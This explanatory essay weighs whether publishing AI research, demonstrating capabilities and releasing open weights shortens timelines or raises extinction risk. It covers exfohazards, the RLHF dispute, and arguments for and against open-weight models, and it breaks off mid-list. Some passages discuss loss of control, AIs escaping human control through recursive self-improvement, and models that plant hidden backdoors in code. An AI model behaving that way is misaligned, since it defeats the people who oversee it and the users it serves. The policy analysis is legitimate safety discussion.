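# Publishing, public demonstrations and open-weight release: which AI activities speed up progress or raise extinction risk

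## The three activities and how to compare their effects

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about which AI work, if any, does more harm than good. Some argue that certain kinds of work make AI systems more capable faster than anyone learns to control them, and that people should stop doing that work. They most often name three activities: publishing capability breakthroughs, demonstrating new abilities in public, and releasing the weights of powerful models.

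Critics of the three activities say that they shorten timelines, raise extinction risk, or both. A timeline is how long it will take AI systems to reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all AI research themselves. Extinction risk is the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans. Much of the debate is about the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not.

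### Publishing, demonstrating and releasing weights

A capability breakthrough is a method or finding that lets models do something new, or do the same things with much less computing power. One example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning. Most leading general-purpose models now use it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that 88% of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes. One was the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between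 a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both ideas reached the rest of the field through published papers.

A public demonstration uses a product, a demo or an announced result to show that a model can do something, whether or not the developer discloses the method. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The company published the proof and a version for the proof checker Lean, but did not release the model. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that the run grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000 and used millions of dollars in computing. Outsiders learned what the model could do but very little about how to build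 one. OpenAI said it released the result to report on its AI's progress.

OpenAI had asked the model to solve all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. AI researchers use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that existing hardware or models could produce but that nobody has yet drawn out, and a demonstration can reveal them.

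The third activity is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) to release the full weights by November 4. For twelve days K3.1 Pro was a closed model, meaning that people could use it only through its developer's own apps and programming interface. Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. K3.1 Pro is now an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify.

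Open-weight does not mean open-source. Under the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The G7 digital and technology ministers (2026), in *G7 Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, proposed a scale with four steps:

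- Weights Available AI: free weights, under a license that restricts their use
- Open Weights AI: free weights, under an open-source license
- Open Source AI: the training code as well, and the training data unless law or technical limits prevent sharing it
- Open Source AI with Open Data: everything, including all the training data

RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied this scale to 40 prominent models that were not closed. Half fell on the lowest step, half on the next, and none qualified as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Fully open models exist, such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, but RedMonk did not consider them competitive with the models in its sample.

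The difference matters for speed because training code and data help show how a model was made, while weights are the finished product. A rival who downloads only the weights can run the model, adapt it, or use it for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but still has to work out how to train a better one. In practice the activities overlap, because developers often publish some training code or data alongside the weights. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for instance, has released part of its training code and its distillation scripts, though not the whole pipeline.

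### What AI progress consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress at the frontier: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Rough estimates put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at twofold to sixfold a year.

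All three depend on people and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how these factors interact. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Efficiency, training compute and data together determine how capable a model is. Researchers raise efficiency by coming up with ideas and testing them, which takes additional compute. Capable models earn revenue, which pays for more chips and data. AI systems also do a growing share of the research themselves. This is called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement when the research is fully automated.

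The inputs can limit one another. A lab with good ideas but too few chips cannot test those ideas. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the efficiency gains from transformers and Chinchilla scaling also depend on scale. A published method may therefore be much more useful to a developer with a very large amount of compute than to a university group.

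Publishing improves the algorithms of every developer who reads and uses the paper. Open-weight release gives developers a model that someone else has already spent the compute, data and money to train. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, points out that adapting a released model takes far less compute than the original training, so more people can take part in research. But CSET also says release could slow progress, because customers may use free models instead of paid ones, which cuts the revenue of the companies that fund the most expensive research.

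Demonstrations mainly affect how much money and talent go into AI, and these effects too can oppose each other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, consider the effect of speeding up an AI application that is peripheral to core AI research, such as a tool for automated negotiation. Success could shorten timelines by adding to hype and investment, but it could also lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. They expect the net effect to be very small. A striking result from a frontier model might have a larger effect.

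A demonstration also shows rivals that something is possible. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort began this way. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), its staff heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, and launched agents that found the proof about 88 hours later. OpenAI credited both the rumors and a jump in its model's performance, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects. Still, rumors that included no method helped direct a great deal of compute at a problem within days.

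### Speed, spread and extinction

People arguing about these activities often conflate two kinds of harm, speed and spread. Speed means that a dangerous capability arrives sooner, so safety researchers, governments and defenders have less time to prepare. Spread means that more actors hold the capability, and any of them might misuse it or lose control of it.

OpenAI's proof gave no one a model, so any harm it did through AI progress came from speed. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the opposite case, since it left the best public score where it was but changed who could hold and alter a model of that level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first matching an open model's score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days, measured from Anthropic's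 Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same score earlier in private, so the gap to the true frontier could be longer. An open-weight release can still add to speed indirectly if other developers learn from the model or build on it. The transformer paper added to both speed and spread, since it improved the best models and let many more developers build good ones.

Extra time helps with the risks from faster progress but does much less about the risks from wider access. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards of open-weight models and can run them where no one monitors their use.

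The risk of extinction is also different from the risk of a lesser catastrophe. A terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen might kill millions of people and leave billions alive. Many arguments that AI could cause extinction instead involve what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control." Loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone, so these arguments need a further step to get from there to extinction.

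Criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, so investigators can study the results. For dangers from future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Proof that a released model helped thieves break into a bank would be good evidence about the release's effect on crime but weak evidence about its effect on extinction risk. The same release could even increase crime while reducing extinction risk, if it let independent researchers find a flaw that would otherwise have led to a loss of control.

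### A yardstick, with invented numbers

A simple formula puts these considerations on one scale. It is an illustration and leaves out a good deal, including any interaction between its terms:

change in extinction probability = m × h + q − s

Here m is the number of months by which the act brings dangerous capability forward, and h is the extinction probability that each lost month adds, so m × h is the harm from speed. The harm from spread is q, the extinction probability that wider possession adds. The act's safety benefits reduce the extinction probability by s.

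The term m is the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier dangerous capability arrives because of an act than it would have without it. The arrival date may move much less than the date of a paper. A method that appears a year early does little if everyone must wait for chips to use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe how market forces and improving technology can erase a head start, though even a short-lived one may matter if it comes at a crucial time. They assess speeding up an application in a similar way to the formula, comparing the benefit of having it earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been after a delay.

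Suppose a lab publishes a new training method together with some safety findings. Let m be 2 months, h 0.05 percentage points per month, q 0.02 points and s 0.05 points. The speed term is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and the total is 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.05 = +0.07 percentage points. This raises the risk of extinction by 7 in 10,000, so on these numbers the lab should not publish.

If a rival would have published the same method two weeks later, m is only 0.5, the speed term falls to 0.025, and the total is 0.025 + 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.005. Publishing now then slightly reduces the risk. The method and the paper are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from when someone else would have published. With the other numbers fixed, the sign changes where m equals (s − q) / h, which is 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

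| Invented case | m × h | q | s | Total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival close behind | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Rival two weeks behind, without the safety findings | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.005 |
| Rival two weeks behind, with the same safety findings and the same readers | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | +0.0175 |

The last row shows a limit to the "someone else would have done it" defense. If the rival would also have supplied the safety findings and reached the same readers, the lab brings those forward by only two weeks as well. Every term shrinks to a quarter of its first value, so the act is less harmful but still harmful on balance. It becomes beneficial only if the lab offers some safety benefit that the rival would not.

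Many developers release competing open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote in October that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western ones if the American companies Meta and Reflection had not released new models. A developer with a mid-ranked model can fairly say that its own release changes little, but this argument is weaker for a developer with a leading model. If twenty developers each reason that the other nineteen would release anyway, each finds its own share of the harm close to zero, even though together they make the capability available to everyone.

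Nobody has measured m, h, q or s well. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed estimates of yearly algorithmic progress across all of training, which range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, and found no data on how much labs spend running AI models for research. Both problems make m uncertain. The value of h depends on how much safer one more month would make the world, and no experiment can rerun history to measure that. For q and s, CSET judged that the effects of open models are often ambiguous or hard to quantify, and observed that people facing this uncertainty rely on whichever benefits or risks they already prioritize.

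The main disputes follow from these gaps. People who think m and h are large want researchers to withhold some findings as exfohazards, meaning information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known. Many of them also favor differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. Defenders of openness expect a large s, because more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. Some developers argue that working at the frontier and showing what models can do also add to s. Their critics reply that this attracts investment and raises m. Others think that compute and automated AI research determine how fast AI progresses, which would make m small for all three activities. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over q, and so over marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what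 people could already do with closed models, older open models or the internet.

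## The case for holding back research that speeds capabilities

### Differential technological development

The argument for holding back AI research draws on an older idea about technology in general. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so someone will get around almost any ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom concluded that people should concentrate on how fast different technologies arrive and in what order, which they can influence. He called this differential technological development, and he meant it to favor beneficial technologies, especially protective ones.

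In biology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He considered work neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country does it. He also warned that a secret or a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people share it.

Bostrom did not use this principle to argue for slowing AI. He listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies most worth promoting. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Anyone who uses his principle against AI research therefore needs the further premise that superintelligence is more dangerous if it comes sooner. Most of them base this premise on alignment, the problem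 of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment research takes a certain number of years, faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to finish it before superintelligence arrives.

### Why years may matter more than effort

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, illustrates this premise with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. The model also assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is 26 years away. Research that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only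 24 years, so the four long problems stay unsolved even if the same research completes the other 900 person-years of work.

On this model, a researcher who produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress may be making a bad trade. Soares thinks many such trades give up scarce serial time for work that a larger field could do quickly later. Observing how existing models behave is work of this kind, because thousands of people can do it at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is slower, and he compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity.

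Rob Bensinger (2022), in *Thoughts on AGI Organizations and Capabilities Work*, reports Soares's view that alignment researchers don't need stronger models to study, because they still understand existing ones too poorly. Soares accepts that more capable models would teach researchers something and that some alignment work has to wait until AGI exists. But he expects at most a few years between the first AGI and the point where someone destroys the world with it, and he thinks some mistakes along the way would be fatal. He therefore thinks researchers would need a detailed plan beforehand, with only the loose ends left for the final years.

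The toy model's numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much of alignment research is serial. Critics note that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineering projects often go much faster when more people join, as they did in wartime. Soares's side replies that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem. Capabilities research may also have serial bottlenecks. If so, work that speeds up only its parallel parts would barely change when AGI arrives, and would leave alignment researchers nearly as much time.

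AI systems might also do the slow thinking themselves and compress decades of it into months. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers this possibility and one way it could fail. In an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, broad automation of science might come only after most of the time for alignment has gone. If so, the years before automation are still valuable, and research that shortens them still does harm.

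### Exfohazards

People who accept this argument need a word for knowledge they would rather keep from spreading. "Infohazard" was already in use, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022) that it covers two different things. He wanted to keep it for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He settled on "exfohazard" for information such as a recipe for making nuclear weapons cheaply from household materials. The average individual would probably benefit from knowing the recipe, because they could sell it, but everyone is safer if nobody knows it. Not everyone adopted the new word, partly because people who work on biological threats already used "infohazard" in the broader sense.

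A true infohazard is best left undiscovered, while an exfohazard is safe with anyone who can keep it to themselves. DaemonicSigil (2023) applies this to capabilities research in *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, saying that someone can safely write the code, run it, learn from it and tell only a few trusted colleagues, unless the code accidentally turns out to be the start of a self-improving AI. Treating an idea as an exfohazard is therefore a reason to restrict who hears about it, but does not by itself rule out the research.

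### Leake's argument for silence

In May 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued that nearly all ideas about AI are potential exfohazards. She sees alignment and capabilities as a race, so she asks whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. An idea that speeds up both can still make the outcome worse. Her argument has four steps:

1. Very little research helps only alignment. A design for an aligned system is usually a few changes away from an unaligned one, and anyone building AI can use work that makes it more helpful or easier to understand.
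2. Building some superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, and many more people are trying to do it, with much more money.
3. It is hard to know in advance which ideas will make things better.
4. Alignment researchers may need outside ideas less than capabilities researchers do, if the people drawn to alignment tend to be better at working things out for themselves.

She concludes that researchers should share ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. This includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, because she argues that OpenAI would use anything it learned from such work to build dangerous systems faster. She makes exceptions for writing that helps people reason better or persuades them to leave capabilities work. She also thinks it is usually good to publish research on what goals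 an AI should have, rather than how to give it those goals, though even this could backfire.

Rough headcounts support her second step. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) uses an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and gives a guess of at least 100,000 people working on machine learning and AI. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees worked on its scalable alignment team. Her fourth step is much weaker. A capabilities researcher can test an idea by training a model and checking whether its performance improves. Someone with a theory about how an AI might deceive its developers often has no such test, and may depend more on other researchers to find the mistakes.

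Leake rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, because ideas are public to different degrees and drawing attention to a neglected one can still do harm. She argues that small effects matter too, since the overall risk depends on many small contributions. She also says that labeling an idea as dangerous doesn't help, because capabilities researchers can use the label to find it. She admits that alignment would be harder if nobody published, but thinks this would still be better than the current situation. Later in the discussion, she said more modestly that too many people published by default and that she wanted them to weigh the effects first.

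She knew from experience what researchers lose by not publishing. In an earlier post, *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, she wrote that publishing helped her think more clearly, brought her feedback and let other people build on her ideas. She wanted a way to choose who could read each post. Without one, she sent unlisted drafts to the few people she trusted and felt able to message.

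### Has interpretability sped up capabilities?

Interpretability is a good test of Leake's rule, because many people who worry about extinction consider it some of the most useful safety work. There are a few signs of the spillover she fears. For example, the designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* is about H3, but one researcher argued in the discussion there that the example should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction, because most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks turn out not to matter much.

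*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the stronger claim that long study of attention, the mechanism that transformers use to pick out relevant input, led to many fundamental improvements to models. The essay uses this to defend interpretability against people who think it is useless, though Leake would see it as evidence of harm. But the essay counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability, so its examples do not show that publishing safety researchers' more specialized work has the same effect.

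Soares doubts that interpretability researchers are close to findings that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thinks secrecy would hold back a field that needs to grow. But he expects that if the field succeeds, it will find serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe, and will have to start working in private before then. His reasoning suggests that the small effects so far are weak evidence about the future. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it has not yet explained much about how models work, and better explanations could help both capabilities and safety.

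### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both sides of the debate cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) most often as an example of safety research that sped up AI. In the standard version, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step toward supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF and which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months.

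Critics say RLHF turned models that only predicted text into a product people wanted. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued against it in the discussion of that post. Habryka called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He added that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only capabilities lab besides OpenAI that had set up its own RLHF system, and much of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI.

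Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He expected that OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same result by training the model to imitate good conversations. He also thought other developers would have adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) once it became commercially important.

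The technical evidence does not settle this. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But the two models may also have had different initial training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Ratings on ordinary tasks may also miss the rare bad answers that stop a company from releasing a product. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano suspected that the problem was poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

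The two disagreed less once they put numbers on their views. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly toward AGI than most AI investment did. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought AGI forward by a few days. All of these are personal guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. The larger figures are for ChatGPT's launch and do not isolate the effect of publishing RLHF papers. OpenAI could have launched a similar chatbot even if it had kept the method secret.

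A commenter argued that if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something earlier or better can matter even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits, as in the standard given earlier.

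He thought the benefits of RLHF were large. Researchers had to build the simple method before they could study how it fails, and several more ambitious proposals for supervising AI use the same ingredients. He compared delaying AI by making it less useful with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will dislike taxes more. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created a capability overhang, in which people underestimate AI for longer and then face faster change when they catch up. He answered the serial-time argument by saying that he expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous.

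But Christiano also conceded that the follow-up methods he had wanted to test needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF, and he found this the most convincing argument that his work had achieved little. He also thought that safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF. This supports caution about working directly on capabilities much more than it supports withholding safety research in general.

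### What silence would cost

One reply to Leake uses the same headcounts that support her argument. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all of them are equally good researchers. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by about 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, safety research might slow by half. For this to slow capabilities by as much, each safety researcher's published work would have to help capabilities as much as five full-time capabilities researchers do. At the 2023 ratio of about 300 to one, it would have to help as much as more than 150 do. The 50% slowdown is an assumption, but even if it were much smaller, not publishing would still seem to set safety back more than it slows capabilities.

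Individual contributions vary widely around these averages. Christiano guessed that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which is many times the average person's share in a field of tens of thousands. A few findings probably account for most of the harm, and a rule that screens for those would sacrifice much less than general silence. Leake's third step is a problem for any such rule, since someone has to recognize the dangerous findings in advance. Her critics think this is easier than she suggests. Capabilities researchers see far more ideas than they can try, and mostly ignore those without strong experimental support. A safety researcher who runs the experiments needed to convince them will usually know that the work is about capabilities.

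Avoiding discussion of capabilities may also impair people's thinking. DaemonicSigil describes a community whose members avoid ideas that might help capabilities, and come to avoid related subjects too. They work around a forbidden point or drop the line of thought. Some will not even mention a published paper they consider a major advance, for fear of drawing attention to it. DaemonicSigil would not publish the design of a powerful AGI, but thinks people who cannot discuss large parts of a problem are unlikely to solve it.

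The usual answer is to share such ideas within trusted groups, which would preserve some of the feedback. Skeptics doubt that this works on a large scale, because a group big enough to compete with the leading AI companies will attract spies and suffer leaks, while one small enough to keep secrets may have too few people to do good research. Small groups also favor researchers who already know the right people. Newcomers usually make their names by publishing, which they couldn't do if they had to keep their work secret.

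Secrecy could also make it harder for safety researchers to foresee new capabilities. In 2023, programs such as AgentGPT, which had a language model plan and carry out a series of tasks by itself, surprised many people who worked on alignment, though a few had expected something similar. One researcher suggested that secrecy might cause more such surprises, because safety researchers would keep their forecasts to themselves while capabilities researchers kept talking openly. He still favored keeping the existing restrictions on balance. Leake's rule lets safety researchers read what others publish, so they would lose only what they would have learned from one another.

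### How holders of this view rank the activities

According to Bensinger, Soares considers capabilities work harmful even in private, because information leaks out over time. Soares thinks publishing it is worse, and he counts as publishing any announcement that something can be done, even if the developer keeps the method secret. A reader suggested that announcing a result without the method does less harm than a full paper but much more than silence, and Bensinger agreed that such announcements can speed up others' work a great deal.

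Soares says that people who want AI research kept private should worry about open capabilities work long before they worry about interpretability. But Leake asks alignment researchers to stop publishing too.

Bensinger's ranking, which is mainly about shortening timelines, does not include open-weight release, but the same essay gives a reason to worry about it. Soares expects disaster partly because AGI technology will spread until someone destroys the world by accident, and releasing the weights of an AGI system would spread it directly. This concern is strongest for models close to AGI and much weaker for models behind the frontier.

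Soares recommends restraint even if nobody else follows, arguing that one lab can delay AGI slightly by no longer publishing. He wants a pause rather than a permanent ban because he thinks a future without AGI would lose most of its potential value. MIRI has since turned to governments. Its November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain AI research. MIRI wants the rule to be worldwide because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

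## The case for open publication and open weights

MIRI wants governments to limit AI training and some AI research. In July 2026, hundreds of technology companies asked the US government for almost the opposite in an open letter defending open-weight models.

### The July 2026 letter

Twenty-five companies and groups released the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24, after the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. They were responding to that debut and to the Trump administration, which had considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Microsoft helped to organize the letter, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* lists Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and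 Hugging Face among the other signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 in early August.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." Once a developer releases the weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories do not think these risks justify a ban. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to leave ordinary distillation alone and to deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models.

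The letter is about American competitiveness and security. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, so anyone who applies its arguments to extinction risk has to extend them.

### Outside scrutiny

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Researchers with the weights can examine a model, look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The precedent is open-source software, which supports most of the internet. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, gives examples of what auditors might find, such as a tendency to put hidden backdoors in code or to repeat foreign propaganda.

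Scrutiny also helps outsiders make models more capable, so it is not obvious that safety gains more than capabilities do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gave two reasons why it might. Safety is harder to test than capabilities, so developers can more easily fool themselves about it, and outsiders can correct their mistakes. Outside researchers may also be more willing than the developer to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it. Bostrom noted that the second reason could reverse for an unusually careful developer, since openness would let in people who care less about safety.

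The comparison with open-source software is limited because releasing a safer version of a model doesn't stop people from misusing the old one. A bug fix protects users who install it, but someone who wants to misuse a model can keep using the old weights, which stay in circulation. Scrutiny is most useful for finding flaws that hurt the user, such as a backdoor, and for giving developers lessons they can apply to their next model. Those lessons could matter for extinction risk if the flaws in today's models resemble the flaws in much more capable ones.

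### Tools for defenders

Attackers already use advanced AI, and the signatories say defenders therefore need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same argument in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen their own systems and the world would be more secure than it is now. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.

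Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. This example shows that open models are useful to defenders, but not that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Many defenders could also use closed models. They need open ones most when a provider refuses to help with security work or when their data is too sensitive to send to another company.

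### Dependence on a few providers

A closed model is a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it. Someone may break into the provider's systems, the provider may change the model or stop offering it, or a government may intervene, as the US government did when it pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that, at the time, Anthropic itself made much the same argument as the letter.

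Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever happens to its developer, so a hospital that uses one can't lose access to it. Critics of open release object to this because criminals keep their access too.

Open weights also let users adapt a model to their own work, keep the results and change hosting companies. Users can keep their data on their own machines instead of trusting a provider's privacy promises. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These benefits have little to do with extinction risk, but losing them would be one of the drawbacks of a restriction.

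### Concentrated power

Many supporters of openness fear that a small group will control advanced AI and use it to control everyone else. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when he said the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI." *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

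Zuckerberg extends this argument to extinction risk. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict. In his view, safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and businesses have their own AI agents that compete with and check one another. He thinks the most dangerous situation would be one where leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

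He recognizes that recursive self-improvement could upset this balance. If an AI system learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, it could outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute. He suggests that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time, but that depends on luck. He also wants companies to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while leaving most of it under people's direction, which depends on competing companies to keep holding back compute that could help them win.

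Bostrom had already questioned whether having many AI systems would keep people safe. The AIs might check one another without serving human interests. He compared this to competition among early humans, which did little to help the other human species they lived alongside. AIs that share a design might also share a flaw, and openness makes shared designs more likely because labs can reuse one another's code.

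Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use the agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. But wide adoption would show only that the agents had seemed trustworthy so far, which is weak evidence about the behavior of much more capable successors.

His argument also supports wide access more directly than it supports open weights, since a company can give billions of people access to a closed model. Releasing the weights adds a guarantee that the company cannot later change the model or take it away. People will value that guarantee if they mainly fear AI companies, but not if they mainly fear misuse.

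Releasing weights also doesn't spread computing power. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, but a company with large data centers can run vastly more copies. Bostrom expected that compute and data would decide who led if everyone had the same algorithms, and that influence over the future would then follow existing wealth and power more closely. He also described a case where openness would help a small group take control. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, the group could build on everyone else's published work and find that idea first.

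### Anthropic's reply

In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He was responding partly to reports that officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open models. He argued that such a ban would do nothing about misuse because those likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses.

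Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. It wouldn't matter whether that government released the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His secondary concern is that powerful models may help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, or have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because developers lose control of a model once they release it.

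He supports three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
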